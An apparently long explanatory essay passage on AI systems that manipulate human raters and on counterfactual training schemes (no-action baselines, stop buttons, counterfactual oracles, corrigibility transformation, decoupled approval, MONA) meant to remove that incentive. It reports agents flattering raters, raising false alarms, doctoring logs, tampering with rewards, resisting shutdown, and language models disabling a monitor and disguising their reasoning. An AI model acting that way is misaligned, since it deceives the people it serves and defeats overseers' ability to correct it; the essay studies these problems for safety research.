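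Real developers would have to train and evaluate with a learned model of users instead of the users' true preferences. When Carroll and colleagues trained long-term recommenders this way, the true sums were 15.52 with the penalty and 3.36 without. The learned model ranked the two recommenders correctly but estimated the unpenalised one's sum at 7.17, more than double the true value. A developer relying on the model would have picked the right recommender but badly underestimated the harm done by the other.

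The penalised recommenders were also trained to maximise this sum, so a high sum shows that the training worked, not that users were better off. Carroll and colleagues chose an environment in which a long-term recommender would act on its incentive to shift preferences, and they say that this won't happen in every real setting. They also expect real preferences to change in more complicated ways, for instance through beliefs about the world.

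Calling one shift natural involves a judgement too. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, which Micah Carroll also co-wrote, points out that users might become more polarised, or move left or right, even without the recommender. A penalty would then push the system to let that happen. The absence of a recommender could also mean a feed in date order, a competitor's feed or no platform at all.

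### The doctor and the salesman

Suppose a food supplement does nothing to prevent colds. A doctor talks to a patient who is 90% sure that it works and lowers the patient's confidence to 10%. A salesman talks to a customer who is 10% sure and raises her confidence to 90%. Both have changed someone's belief by 80 percentage points.

The salesman's change is the reverse of the doctor's, so any distance for which d(p, q) = d(q, p) gives them the same penalty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is not symmetric, but it comes to 0.8 × ln 9, or about 1.76, in both cases, because it treats "works" and "does not work" alike and has no term for which of them is true.

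Raising λ makes matters worse if people prefer good news. Suppose the customer gives the salesman 9, the patient gives the doctor 7, and either would have given 5 for silence. With d equal to 0.8, the doctor does better to say nothing once λ passes 2.5, but the salesman does better to talk until λ reaches 5. A penalty large enough to stop the salesman's lie therefore also stops the doctor's correction.

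The penalty also discourages the assistant from protecting the customer. If the salesman is about to reach a customer who trusts him, her no-action belief is 90%. An assistant that warns her in time keeps her belief at 10% and incurs the full penalty for a change of 80 points, whereas one that does nothing incurs no penalty.

Some systems are designed to change beliefs. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* gives the example of a program that chooses the order of maths exercises so that students learn more. The program would be useless if it had no incentive to influence students' beliefs, and a student can meaningfully consent to that influence. The paper uses this example to argue against proposals to classify all intentional influence as manipulation.

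Researchers who measure belief change usually add a comparison group or a second measure to help interpret it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) compares people who have talked to an AI with a group who received the information on a static flip card. It records whether each person's initial belief strengthened or flipped, and reports the odds relative to the flip-card group. That group provides a concrete no-action comparison on average, but it cannot show what any one person would have believed. The study also separately measures how often the model behaves manipulatively, since a large change in belief could come from good arguments.

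*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) measures belief shift to test whether an interface that exposes manipulative tactics can protect people. The AI model in the study is deliberately manipulative and pursues a hidden objective, so the researchers know which direction of belief change to worry about. A developer whose system learned to manipulate people during training would not know this.

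### Penalising only some changes

An obvious repair is to penalise only movement away from the truth. If t is 1 when a claim is true and 0 when it is false, the penalty on a rater's probability for that claim becomes

λ · max( 0, |b(a) − t| − |b(0) − t| )

The penalty is now zero for the doctor and 0.8λ for the salesman. But somebody has to supply t. If the rater supplies it, a system that has fooled her avoids the penalty, and an honest system that contradicts her mistake is penalised. If the developers know t for every claim that matters, they could usually score the work directly and would need her opinion less. The rule is more practical for spot checks, such as tests on servers where developers have planted faults, though a system that learned to recognise those checks could behave well only during them.

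It is also not enough to measure the rater's accuracy on one claim. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* notes that someone who wants to keep you off a plane can tell you about real recent crashes. Your beliefs about those crashes become more accurate, but your estimate of the danger of your own flight probably becomes less accurate. The penalty would therefore have to cover every belief that a statement might affect. Preferences pose a different problem, because when the agent argues a rater out of caring about lapsed customers, her new preference is neither more nor less accurate than her old one.

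Another repair is to penalise only covert influence. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* defines covertness as the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change her behaviour, beliefs or preferences. It classes influence she knows about as persuasion if she accepts it and coercion if she does not. This criterion needs no list of true claims, and it applies to preferences as well as beliefs.

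But it does not settle even the simple pair of cases. The customer knows that the salesman wants to change her mind, but not that his claim is false. Whether his influence is covert depends on what she has to be unaware of, and according to the paper, there is probably no answer that holds in every context. People may not know how a system makes decisions, how it was trained, or that it is operating at all. If not knowing how it makes decisions is enough, nearly everything a modern AI system does is covert.

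Manipulation can also be open. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* cites guilt trips, which can work on people who see what is happening, and recommends treating covertness as a useful proxy that sometimes backfires. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) calls covertness a common or salient feature of manipulation but does not claim that it is either necessary or sufficient, and acknowledges counterexamples from the philosopher Michael Klenk.

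Covertness is also hard to measure. Asking people whether they noticed a system's influence can prompt them to say yes, and even the designers may not understand the strategies a system has learned. A system penalised for covert influence might also learn to attach a standard warning that it is trying to persuade the reader, which would lower its measured covertness even if nobody read the warning.

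The third repair counts only changes that the person would not endorse. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* suggests asking users in advance how they want to be influenced, for example how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month, and asking afterwards whether they approve of the change. The paper adds that platforms have a conflict of interest over some of these wishes, and that it may be wrong to respect other wishes.

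Whether a rater endorses a change in her beliefs depends heavily on when she is asked. The patient is 90% sure that her supplement works, so she might refuse beforehand to be talked out of it. The customer will endorse her new belief if she is asked afterwards, because she now thinks it is true. Relying on endorsement after the fact therefore rewards the manipulation that succeeds most completely.

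A better test is whether the rater would keep her new belief after learning how she acquired it. A patient would keep her new view after learning that her doctor relied on sound clinical trials, but a customer would drop hers after learning that the salesman made up the trials he cited. This test matches the definition of manipulation used here, and it separates the two cases without anyone having to decide in advance whether the claim is true. Developers could approximate it by having a third party explain to a sample of raters how their beliefs were changed, and penalising only the part of the change that then disappears.

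However, the debriefing is limited by what the investigator knows. If an agent has deleted its error messages and the investigator cannot recover them, the investigator has nothing to tell the rater. The investigator also influences the rater, and could talk her out of a justified belief by making honest persuasion sound sinister. Of the three repairs, this one comes closest to separating manipulation from honest persuasion, but it would be expensive and it moves part of the problem to the investigator.

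### Defining manipulation or fixing the human's choice

In 2021, users of the Alignment Forum and LessWrong discussed whether designers should try to draw this line at all. They started from corrigibility, the property of an AI system that lets people correct it or shut it down.

In *Formalizing Policy-Modification Corrigibility*, Alex Turner, who had helped to introduce the stepwise baseline, suggested that manipulation overrides what a person does regardless of her goals, whereas persuasion still lets her goals matter. After honest persuasion, someone who likes red shoes buys red shoes and someone who likes blue shoes buys blue ones. If everybody buys red, something has manipulated them. His formal measure is the most information that a human's policy can carry about the AI's later policy. Manipulation that steers everyone to the same correction reduces it.

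Taken literally, the shoe test doesn't count the salesman's conduct as manipulation. Customers who want to avoid colds buy his supplement and those who don't mind them do not, so their goals still make a difference. Turner's post also says that manipulation leaves people less able to achieve a wide range of goals and that it can work through biased information. The salesman's conduct fits that description, but applying it requires judging which information is biased.

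In the comments, a user called tailcalled objected more generally that manipulation is easy to define in a toy example, but in a real application anything the designers forget to include is "fully up for grabs". A strong optimiser will find the nearest strategy that the definition does not block. Turner replied that he was offering a measurement and not a solution.

The alternative that tailcalled preferred, set out in *Stop button*, applies a counterfactual to the human's own behaviour. Suppose an AI has some ordinary goal V and a button that shuts it down. Its utility is

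U = B_s + V_f

B_s measures whether the button gets pressed and the AI stops, in an imagined world where a human tries to press it. V_f measures success at the ordinary goal in an imagined world where no human tries. In both worlds, the designers set the human's wish by hand. The AI cannot change that wish by frightening or charming people, so it gains nothing by doing either, and the designers do not have to define manipulation.

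The proposal has drawbacks that tailcalled acknowledged. The AI has a reason to monitor people closely for any sign that they want to press the button. It also has no reason to please them, since its behaviour cannot affect whether they want to stop it. And if it has set other machines to work, it has no reason to connect them to the button.

A user called So8res raised a different objection in the comments on *Stop button*. In real life, people want to shut an AI down because of what they see it doing. An AI might lock the doors to its button, reasoning that people's wish to press it has ordinary causes and that its utility function concerns only wishes set from outside. The author answered that training would include cases in which the AI's own conduct had already alarmed people, and would teach it to let them reach the button. So8res doubted that this training would still work once the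 AI noticed that nobody was setting people's wishes any more.

In *Information bottleneck for counterfactual corrigibility*, published that December, tailcalled conceded much of this for anything more complex than a stop button. The example is an AI that orders food for a meetup. In each training episode, the designers secretly pick a dish and make people ask for it whatever the AI does, so the AI learns to treat their requests as evidence of the right dish. Real guests, however, object just after the AI suggests something they dislike. One such objection could be a coincidence, but after several the AI can infer that the guests are reacting to its suggestions. It then has no reason to respect their objections, because they are no longer evidence about a secretly chosen dish.

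Training does little to prevent this inference, because the chance that scripted guests will appear to react n times in a row falls exponentially with n. The author still thought the method might work for the button, where the AI stops at the first sign of an objection and so learns very little about how people react.

Holding the human's choice fixed removes the incentive to influence it, but influence can still occur as a side effect. *Counterfactual control incentives* makes this point about the recommender rewarded for clicks predicted from users' original opinions, whose posts may still change those opinions. A penalty on the shift itself covers such side effects. In the simulations by Carroll and colleagues, even the unpenalised myopic recommender, whose objective did not depend on users' later preferences, pulled users in the same direction as the long-term one, though less far.

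## Judging by the views the rater would have held without the action

In the stop-button proposal, the designers set a person's wish by hand, so the AI gained nothing by changing it. They could protect a rater's judgement in a similar way, by scoring what the system actually brought about with the beliefs and preferences she would have held if it had done nothing. Write o(a) for the outcome of action a, and b(a) and b(0) for her state of mind with and without the action. Then

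ordinary approval = U( o(a) ; b(a) )

approval by no-action views = U( o(a) ; b(0) )

The action appears twice in the first formula and once in the second. Under the second rule, two actions that lead to the same outcome get the same score, even if they leave the actual rater with different feelings. Frightening her can still raise the score if it changes the outcome, for example by leading her to buy a better server, but not by changing how she judges that outcome. A penalty on belief shifts lowers the system's score for changing her mind, whereas this rule only removes the reward for doing so.

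An unexposed rater, a person whose beliefs the action has not affected, could supply the no-action views. Suppose she scores the server assistant from earlier sections and sees only the log and readings it leaves behind. She values an untouched server at 6. Relative to that, she gives fixing the fault 2, and she gives flattery and the false alarm 0 because she never sees the assistant's messages to the first rater. She still gives hiding errors 2 because the assistant has doctored the log she relies on, even though hiding them leaves the server two points worse than no action.

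Honest reassurance no longer lowers the assistant's rating. An unexposed rater who shares the first rater's needless fear of a crash gives the repair a 4 whether or not the assistant corrects the first rater. The assistant therefore has no reason to preserve the mistake, and no reason to correct it unless the correction changes what happens to the server.

The rule fails when changing someone's mind is the purpose of the action. Without the doctor, the patient would still be 90% sure that her supplement prevents colds, so her no-action self would think the doctor had talked her out of something useful. Without the salesman, his customer would have been only 10% sure, so her no-action self would rightly rate him poorly. Designers can fix the rule by taking only the preferences from the no-action world and getting the facts elsewhere. The patient and the customer both want to avoid colds whoever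 they talk to, and the supplement does not help. By that standard, the doctor has done the patient no harm, and the salesman has sold the customer something useless.

### Rocks, diamonds and a safe policy

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, separate preferences from facts in this way. They study agents whose reward function can change while they work, either because a user corrects it or because the agent interferes with it. In their example, an agent in a small grid world pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area and receives

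reward = Θ_diamond × (diamonds in the area) + Θ_rock × (rocks in the area)

The user wants diamonds and no rocks, so she intends the two Θ values to be +1 and −1. The program starts with a faulty reward function that favours rocks. If the agent visits the user's square, she sets both values correctly. The agent can also flip a value between −1 and +1 by standing on either of two other squares. A standard reinforcement learning agent sets both values to +1 and collects everything.

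A counterfactual reward function removes the gain from flipping. The agent still earns reward for what is actually in the goal area, but the Θ values are those that would have applied if it had followed a fixed "safe" policy. In the example, the safe policy is to walk to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how the user makes corrections can predict that she would have set the reward to favour diamonds. It then collects diamonds and ignores the two squares, since standing on them cannot change what would have happened under the safe policy.

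This safe policy is different from doing nothing. Under a strict no-action counterfactual, the user would never have corrected the values, so the mistake she wanted to correct would remain and the agent would collect rocks. Designers need a reference policy that lets the user say what she wants while influencing her as little as possible.

Everitt and colleagues show that such an agent can have only one reason to interfere with its current reward function, which is to learn more about the hypothetical one. The argument needs three assumptions:

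- The reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions.
- It tells the agent nothing about how the world works.
- The reward for each moment depends on the state of the world, and not on which reward function is in force at the time.

The first assumption easily fails with a human rater, because her preferences guide her actions as well as her scores. An assistant trying to get a bigger server may gain by persuading her to care about speed so that she provides one, even if the result is scored by the preferences she would have held without that persuasion.

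The agent must predict what the user would have told it in a history that never happened. It can learn to do this if the same stable process produces her corrections in that history and in the real one. The paper compares this with an agent that keeps a probability for each thing the user might want and updates it from her behaviour. That agent's designers must supply a formula linking wishes to behaviour, and a formula that assumes the user is roughly rational will not describe a user the agent has manipulated. The counterfactual version needs no such formula, though both can require a lot of computation.

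A correct reward function does not help if its input is false. In another version of the grid world, the agent can add fake diamonds to its own observations. The assistant's doctored log is the same kind of problem. Everitt and colleagues suggest calculating the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world, since an agent that added fake diamonds would know they were fake. But the reward function must then read those beliefs accurately.

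### Learning a wish without shaping it

As Everitt and colleagues report, Armstrong and colleagues (2020) call a learning process uninfluenceable if the agent's actions cannot determine which reward function it ends up with, though the agent can still find out which one it is.

A weaker condition is that the agent cannot shift the answer on average. Suppose a manager will decide on Friday whether the server assistant should put speed or security first, and she is equally likely to choose either. On Monday the assistant tosses a coin and enters the result in her settings. The odds are still even, but her decision no longer matters. The assistant may prefer this because it can start work four days earlier. An uninfluenceable process removes that option, because the assistant's goal is whatever she would have chosen on Friday had it waited, and the coin toss provides no information about that.

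The counterfactual reward function is one way to build an uninfluenceable process. Its main drawback is that the assistant has to predict the rater's decision, and it cannot determine what to optimise until it can do so with some confidence.

### Leaving one path out of the score

Sebastian Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt generalised the idea in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022). Designers first choose a part of the world that the system should not use as a means to an end, called the delicate part. Training then counts only the effects of an action that do not pass through the delicate part. If M(a) is the state of that part after action a and M(0) is its state after a default action, the objective changes from U(a, M(a)) to U(a, M(0)). If M is the rater's views, the new objective is the rule at the start of this section.

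This method can be applied to the recommender system described earlier, with users' opinions as the delicate part. Suppose the system is choosing four articles for a user's feed. She clicks on gardening articles half the time. She initially clicks on partisan political articles 40% of the time, but seeing one hardens her opinions, and she then clicks on 90% of them. Four gardening articles get 2 clicks on average, while four political ones get 0.4 + 3 × 0.9 = 3.1. If the system predicts clicks from the opinions she would have held without seeing the articles, it predicts only 4 × 0.4 = 1.6 clicks for four political articles, so it chooses gardening.

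The system needs to predict what her opinions would have been and how someone with those opinions would respond to the second, third and fourth political articles. No one can observe those responses directly, because every real user who reaches the second article has already seen the first.

This gap in the data can make the method fail. Suppose the first political article also teaches her the politicians' names. In the records, hardened opinions and familiar names always appear together. One model might attribute the rise to 90% to her opinions and another to her knowledge of the names, and both would fit the records equally well. If designers put her original opinions into the second model, it still predicts 90%, and the political feed is again valued at 3.1 clicks. Showing each user a single article would avoid this problem but would leave far less data to learn from.

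### Answers that nobody reads

Stuart Armstrong's counterfactual oracle creates the no-action world instead of imagining it. An oracle here is an AI that only answers questions. After it has written an answer, a random device decides whether to erase the answer before anyone reads it. If the answer is erased, an automatic system later compares a stored copy with what actually happened and rewards the oracle for accuracy. If people do read the answer, the oracle gets no reward. With ε for the chance of erasure,

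expected reward = ε × E[ accuracy, given that nobody reads the answer ]

Since ε multiplies the expected reward for every answer equally, the best answer is the most accurate forecast of a world in which nobody sees it. An oracle's forecast that a company will collapse might cause the collapse if investors read it, but the oracle gets no reward for that.

Developers could use such an oracle to estimate the views a rater would have held without the action. They might ask it what score she will give the server on Friday, and switch off the server assistant whenever the device erases the answer. The erased episodes would show what she thinks when no system has influenced her. With ε at 1%, though, only one answer in a hundred produces feedback. The method also cannot handle questions where the outcome depends on someone reading the answer, such as which repair she will choose after getting advice.

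The design also requires that the oracle be unable to tamper with the automatic scoring and that it optimize only its reward for the current question. If it also optimized later rewards, it could use the answers that people do read to make later questions easier.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) describes several agent designs that use the same method, including a counterfactual oracle. The designer gives an agent a model of a world that deliberately differs from the real one. The agent works out which action would be best in that world and then performs it in the real world. Holtman applies the method to an emergency stop button and to a terminal through which people can improve the agent's reward function, where it suppresses the agent's incentive to manipulate those people. The recommender uses the same approach because it plans as if it could not change the user's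 opinions. Such an agent will sometimes be wrong about the real world, and the designer has to judge which errors are harmless.

### Scoring an action as though the agent had refused correction

A rater who disapproves of an agent's behaviour may retrain it or shut it down, which gives the agent a reason to avoid her disapproval by any available means. In *Corrigibility Transformation* (ICML 2026), Hudson (2025) removes this reason with another counterfactual, judging the action by what it would have been worth if the agent had refused any correction.

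The agent receives a free choice with every action. It can refuse any update to its goal that arrives through an official channel (i = 0) or accept it (i = 1), and a shutdown counts as an update. Let Q(s, a₀) be the total future reward the agent could expect under its original goal if it took action a in state s and refused. The transformed reward is

R_C(s, aᵢ) = Q(s, a₀) + δ · [i = 1]

where the bracket equals 1 if the agent accepts updates and 0 otherwise, and δ is a small positive bonus. The agent receives this reward as soon as it has chosen the action and before it carries it out, and it takes no account of later rewards.

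Suppose an agent earns 32 for reaching a target, multiplied by 0.95 for every step it takes. The direct route takes ten steps and crosses a tile that has a 90% chance of triggering a shutdown request. A detour of four more steps lets the agent press a button that disables the tile. With δ = 8, the plans compare as follows:

| Plan | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route, refuse shutdown | 19.2 | 19.2 |
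| Direct route, accept shutdown | 1.9 | 27.2 |
| Detour to the button, refuse shutdown | 15.6 | 15.6 |
| Detour to the button, accept shutdown | 15.6 | 23.6 |

The distances are invented, but the reward, the discount and the bonus come from Hudson's first experiment. The detour wastes time under either goal because the agent can refuse shutdown without penalty. The bonus makes accepting shutdown better than refusing it, so the agent takes the direct route and lets people shut it down.

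Hudson proves that this works for any goal that does not include its own preservation. He also proves that, until an update arrives, the agent pursues the original goal as well as it would have without the transformation, assuming that an action has the same effects whatever goal the agent holds. The proof leaves a gap, because an agent has no reason to avoid a way of blocking updates that has no downside for it. Developers therefore have to make sure that every way of blocking updates has at least a small downside for the agent.

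In practice a critic, a part of the network that predicts future reward, has to estimate Q. When no update arrives, accepting and refusing lead to the same result, so the critic can learn from either. Training must also include some cases in which an update arrived but did not take effect, so that the critic can learn what happens after a refusal.

Hudson trained 64 small networks for each of several methods in a grid world like this one. With the transformation, the agent accepted shutdown in 89% of test runs, nearly the maximum possible, because the request came only 90% of the time. A standard agent accepted in 6%. When Hudson removed the option to refuse, the agent pressed the button that disabled official requests in 62.5% of runs, so forbidding refusal had mostly led it to resist in another way.

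Another experiment gave three language models coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests. The prompt said that a monitor would read the model's reasoning and shut the model down if it planned to cheat. When the models learned that they could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time. When the prompt instead described the transformed version of the goal, they disabled it 1% of the time, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from about 17% to 0.1%. Hudson changed only the prompt and did not train the models, so these figures show how well models follow a description of a goal.

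The models still cheated on 92% of the tasks, as the transformation implies, because it doesn't change the original goal. If that goal is the rater's approval, Q includes any approval the agent can get by misleading her. The server assistant would still get a 9 for a flattering report. But the agent no longer has a reason to stop the rater from correcting it once she finds out.

*Defining Monitorable and Useful Goals* (Hudson, 2025) applies the same construction to monitors. The agent can overrule a monitor's report without penalty, it receives the reward it would have earned by overruling, and a bonus makes it leave the report alone. The critic now has to predict the reward the agent would have earned without the monitor's intervention. The construction removes the agent's reason to disguise its reasoning but does not make that reasoning easier to follow. Developers might also want to train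 on the bad behaviour a monitor catches, which normally risks teaching a model to hide it. Hudson argues that the construction would reduce this risk, but calls the case far from rigorous and would want much more theory and evidence before recommending such training.

### Ignored corrections and unwelcome questions

A counterfactual reward function can make an agent ignore a legitimate correction. Suppose the server assistant starts deleting old logs to save space, and on Wednesday the rater tells it to stop because she needs them for an audit. If the assistant had done nothing, she would have had no reason to tell it to stop. An assistant that follows only the instructions she would have given in that case keeps deleting the logs. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may ignore an update the user would not have made under the safe policy.

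They respond by letting the user change the learning process itself. The agent plans as if its present learning process will stay in place, so it gains nothing by preventing her from replacing it. If the counterfactual causes trouble, she can switch to a process that simply uses the current reward function. The agent still has no incentive to influence later versions of that function if the first and third assumptions hold, but it also stops preparing for corrections she is likely to make. Designers could also choose a safe policy under which the agent describes its plans to the rater and asks for objections. She would then have mentioned the audit in the counterfactual world too.

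An agent that has an incentive to learn what a user would have said may also question her. This is usually welcome, because an agent that asks about the task is more likely to do it well. But Everitt and colleagues warn that the agent might interrogate her forcefully, and their theorem does not rule this out.

One reply is that the interrogation is part of the outcome, and it would rate badly under her no-action preferences. Whether that is enough to prevent it depends on the stakes. Suppose the agent thinks she is equally likely to want rocks or diamonds. Delivering the right ones is worth 10 and delivering the wrong ones −10, so the agent can expect 0 without more information and 10 if it knows the answer. Her preferences prevent the interrogation only if it rates below −10 under them, or if a polite question would get the answer with a smaller penalty. A reward function that covers only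 rocks and diamonds gives the interrogation no penalty.

### Preferences that change over time

Judging by views the system has not influenced can also preserve views that a person would be better off giving up. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot and initially endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. If developers train the chatbot on his initial preferences, it will encourage those patterns even if he would later have questioned them. Retraining periodically may not help, because the chatbot's influence may have led him to express the same preferences again.

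A no-action counterfactual is better than a snapshot because it accounts for how Charlie would have changed without the chatbot. If he would have grown out of those patterns by spring, the judgement in spring reflects that. But he may have started using the chatbot because he was not going to change on his own.

Carroll and colleagues test such choices on a model in which a person's reward function can change over time. In their main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. In his natural state, Bob rates seeing a conspiracy theory at −100. Seeing one turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates seeing the next at +100. If the system then does nothing, he returns to his natural state. If Bob rates each step with the views he holds at the time, the total for constant exposure over three steps is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100.

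They compare eight objectives that differ in whose views count. The third column below follows from applying each objective to Bob, who starts in his natural state.

| Objective | Views that judge each step | What happens to Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those held at that step | Converted, given three steps or more | Pays for making people easier to please |
| Final reward | Those held at the end | Converted, even with one step | Ignores all earlier views |
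| Initial reward | Those held at the start | Left alone | Locks in the first views |
| Natural shifts reward | Those he would have held at that step under inaction | Left alone | Gives up on improving his views beyond their natural course |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those held at that step, which must develop as they would under inaction | Left alone | May permit little except inaction |
| Myopic reward | Current views, with no regard for later steps | Left alone | Misses long-term harm and limits ability |
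| Privileged reward | One set that the designers consider correct | Depends on their choice | Someone has to choose |
| ParetoUD | Every set he could come to hold | Left alone | May permit only inaction |

Ordinary RLHF resembles the final reward, because a rater compares answers after reading them in full. The natural shifts reward is the rule of this section, extended over time. At each step t, it weights every possible reward function θ by the probability that the person would have held it under inaction:

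maximise E[ Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ | inaction) · R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ]

This rule protects Bob, but it fails in another of the paper's examples, which comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man called Derek longs to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He does nothing about it, though an AI assistant could motivate him. If he became a poet, he would hate it and rate each step of that life at −10. Without the assistant's action, he would go on longing to be a poet, so the views he would have held then favour a life of poetry. The assistant therefore persuades him to become a poet and keeps him at it, however unhappy he becomes. His preferences change because he becomes a poet, as his earlier preferences favoured, and the assistant isn't rewarded for the change itself.

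When Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, judging by his initial views leads to different behavior from judging by the views he would have held under inaction. A system trained on the initial reward keeps showing him conspiracy theories, and would pull him back if he ever lost interest. A system trained on the natural shifts reward soon stops, because Bob would return to his natural state under inaction. This result assumes that people recover when left alone. If Bob stayed a conspiracy theorist under inaction, both systems would keep reinforcing his beliefs.

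The numbers alone do not determine which of Bob's views deserve more weight. Carroll and colleagues point out that the influence can look desirable in a different story with the same mathematical structure. The −100 and +100 could describe a patient who hates exercise until he gets fit and then would not give it up. An objective that protects Bob from conspiracy theories would also keep this patient from exercising.

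The last objective, ParetoUD, is meant to avoid favoring any one of the reward functions a person could come to hold. It accepts a policy only if every one of those functions rates it at least as highly as inaction. Among the accepted policies, it picks one for which any alternative that scores higher under one reward function scores lower under another. The assistant may still influence people within these limits. For Bob, only inaction is acceptable, because his natural self objects to every conspiracy theory.

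Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either permit undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical. They support this with very small invented examples, which prove that each failure is possible but do not show how often it would happen with real users. The examples also assume that the designers know every reward function and how it changes, so measuring people's preferences better would not remove the disagreement between those functions. Where ParetoUD permits only inaction, they suggest that developers consider whether to build the system at all.

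## Approval given before the outcome or for actions not carried out

Judging an action by the views a rater would have held without it requires predicting a state of mind that never existed. Developers can avoid this by asking a real rater to score an action before it has had any effect, or to score one the system did not take. They can also ask her after she has seen the outcome.

### Scoring one action while carrying out another

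In the simplest arrangement, the system describes what it intends to do, waits for a score, and only then acts. The action cannot affect a score that the rater has already given, but she has to be available before every action. The method in Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, gives similar protection without the wait. At each step, the system draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one of them, a, and asks the rater about the other, k, which is called the query. Training uses only the score for the query:

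θ ← θ + α · d̃ · ∇ log π(k | s)

Here θ stands for the policy's parameters, α is a step size, and d̃ is the score the system receives, after any tampering. Tampering can mean changing the recorded score or the person who supplies it. In one of the paper's examples, a personal assistant makes its user's preferences easier to satisfy.

Suppose that carrying out action a adds a bonus c(a) to whatever score comes next. The system then receives d̃ = δ(s, k) + c(a), where δ is the rater's uncorrupted approval. In ordinary training k and a are the same action, so a tampering action collects its own bonus. When the two are independent, the bonus has no effect on the average update:

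E[ c(a) ∇ log π(k | s) ] = E[ c(a) ] · E[ ∇ log π(k | s) ] = 0

The second factor is zero because the scored action can no longer affect the bonus. A variance-reduction baseline leaves the best policy unchanged for the same reason.

Suppose the server assistant's rater would score a repair 8 and a flattering report 6 if she considered each one calmly, but receiving the report makes her add 3 to whatever she scores next.

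| Action carried out | Score if asked about the repair | Score if asked about the report |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | 8 | 6 |
| Flattering report | 11 | 9 |

Ordinary training compares the repair's score of 8 with flattery's 9, so it favours flattery. If the assistant carries out each action half the time, decoupled training compares average scores of 9.5 for the repair and 7.5 for flattery, so the repair scores the full two points higher. Flattery still inflates her scores, but it inflates the repair's score as often as its own.

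### What decoupling requires of the rater

The bonus cancels only if it is the same for every query. Uesato and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many real settings. If the scale stopped at 10, for example, the 11 in the table would become a 10, and the repair's lead would shrink to 1.5.

A bigger problem is what Uesato and colleagues call a self-aggrandizing action, which raises the score only for queries about itself. A false alarm could do this, because a rater who has just read that a crash is coming may think more highly of warnings but not of repairs. Suppose she would normally give a repair 8 and a warning 6, and that issuing a warning adds 4 to her score for warnings. If the assistant issues warnings a fraction p of the time, they score 6 + 4p on average, which exceeds the repair's 8 only when p is above one half. Training therefore makes false alarms more common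 if p starts above one half and rarer if it starts below. Uesato and colleagues suspect that their guarantee may still hold when such actions are unlikely at every step, but they did not prove it.

The rater must also accurately score actions whose results she will never see, and consider a query without being influenced by it. That is easy when the query is "restart the server", but to score a chatbot's answer she has to read it, including any flattery or misleading argument in it. Showing the user a second, independently drawn answer does not help, because the rater is persuaded by the answer she scores. Decoupling therefore offers little protection in ordinary RLHF, where the whole action is a piece of text. It is better suited to agents whose actions affect the rater or the scoring system other than through the text she reads to score them.

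### Agents that can move their own score

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in REALab, a simulated 3D world that stores each score as the distance between two blocks. An agent can change its own score by pushing the blocks. In the main task, the agent collects small apples worth 1 each, then opens a door to a large apple worth 10. A neural network trained on secure rewards supplied the approval, with no specific penalty for tampering.

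| Training method | Episodes with tampering | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Secure feedback | 6% | 14.8 |

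The agent with secure feedback had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% rate suggests how often an agent disturbs them by accident. Approval training without decoupling produced most of the improvement over standard training. The approval agents trained each action only on its own approval, so they had no incentive to seek out the blocks, though they used any they came across on the way to the apples. Decoupling removed much of the remaining tampering. In a second task, where the approval network had learned to give tampering low approval, all the approval agents tampered in only 1–3% of episodes, and decoupling made no clear difference. The detector failed because the agent learned to shift the blocks a little at a time.

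Q-learning, which estimates a score for each action, needed an additional correction. The action and the query are independent draws at each step, but both come from the current policy, so an agent that often tampers is also often asked about tampering. Over a long run, this makes tampering appear to earn high scores. The correction gives more weight to queries the policy rarely makes. In a very small test environment, the agent preferred the right action for more than 80% of training in 98 of 100 runs with the correction, but in only 15 without it.

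The researchers also generated 1,000 small environments at random. Decoupled policy gradients earned more than 80% of the approver's own return in all of them, whereas ordinary approval did so in 35%. These results support the mathematics, but every test involved tampering with a number. No action could flatter or frighten the network that supplied the approval, so the experiments provide little evidence about influence on a person's beliefs.

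### Replacing later rewards with a forecast

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method that David Lindner described on AXRP, with one reward for the result and another for a long-term judgement. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The method addresses reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. A hack can be a single step, such as a flattering answer, or several steps that achieve nothing separately, such as secretly causing a fault on Monday and collecting credit for the repair on Tuesday. MONA is designed to prevent multi-step hacks.

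Ordinary reinforcement learning also credits an action with the rewards that come after it. MONA replaces those later rewards with a forecast, so it trains each action only on

rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is approval, which the paper describes as the overseer's estimate of how much the action improved future prospects. Monday's secret change now earns nothing, because only the rater's expectations on Monday count, and the rater expects nothing from it then.

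MONA's approval also involves a counterfactual comparison, because an improvement is a difference from what would otherwise have happened. A false alarm can therefore raise this approval just as it raises a difference score.

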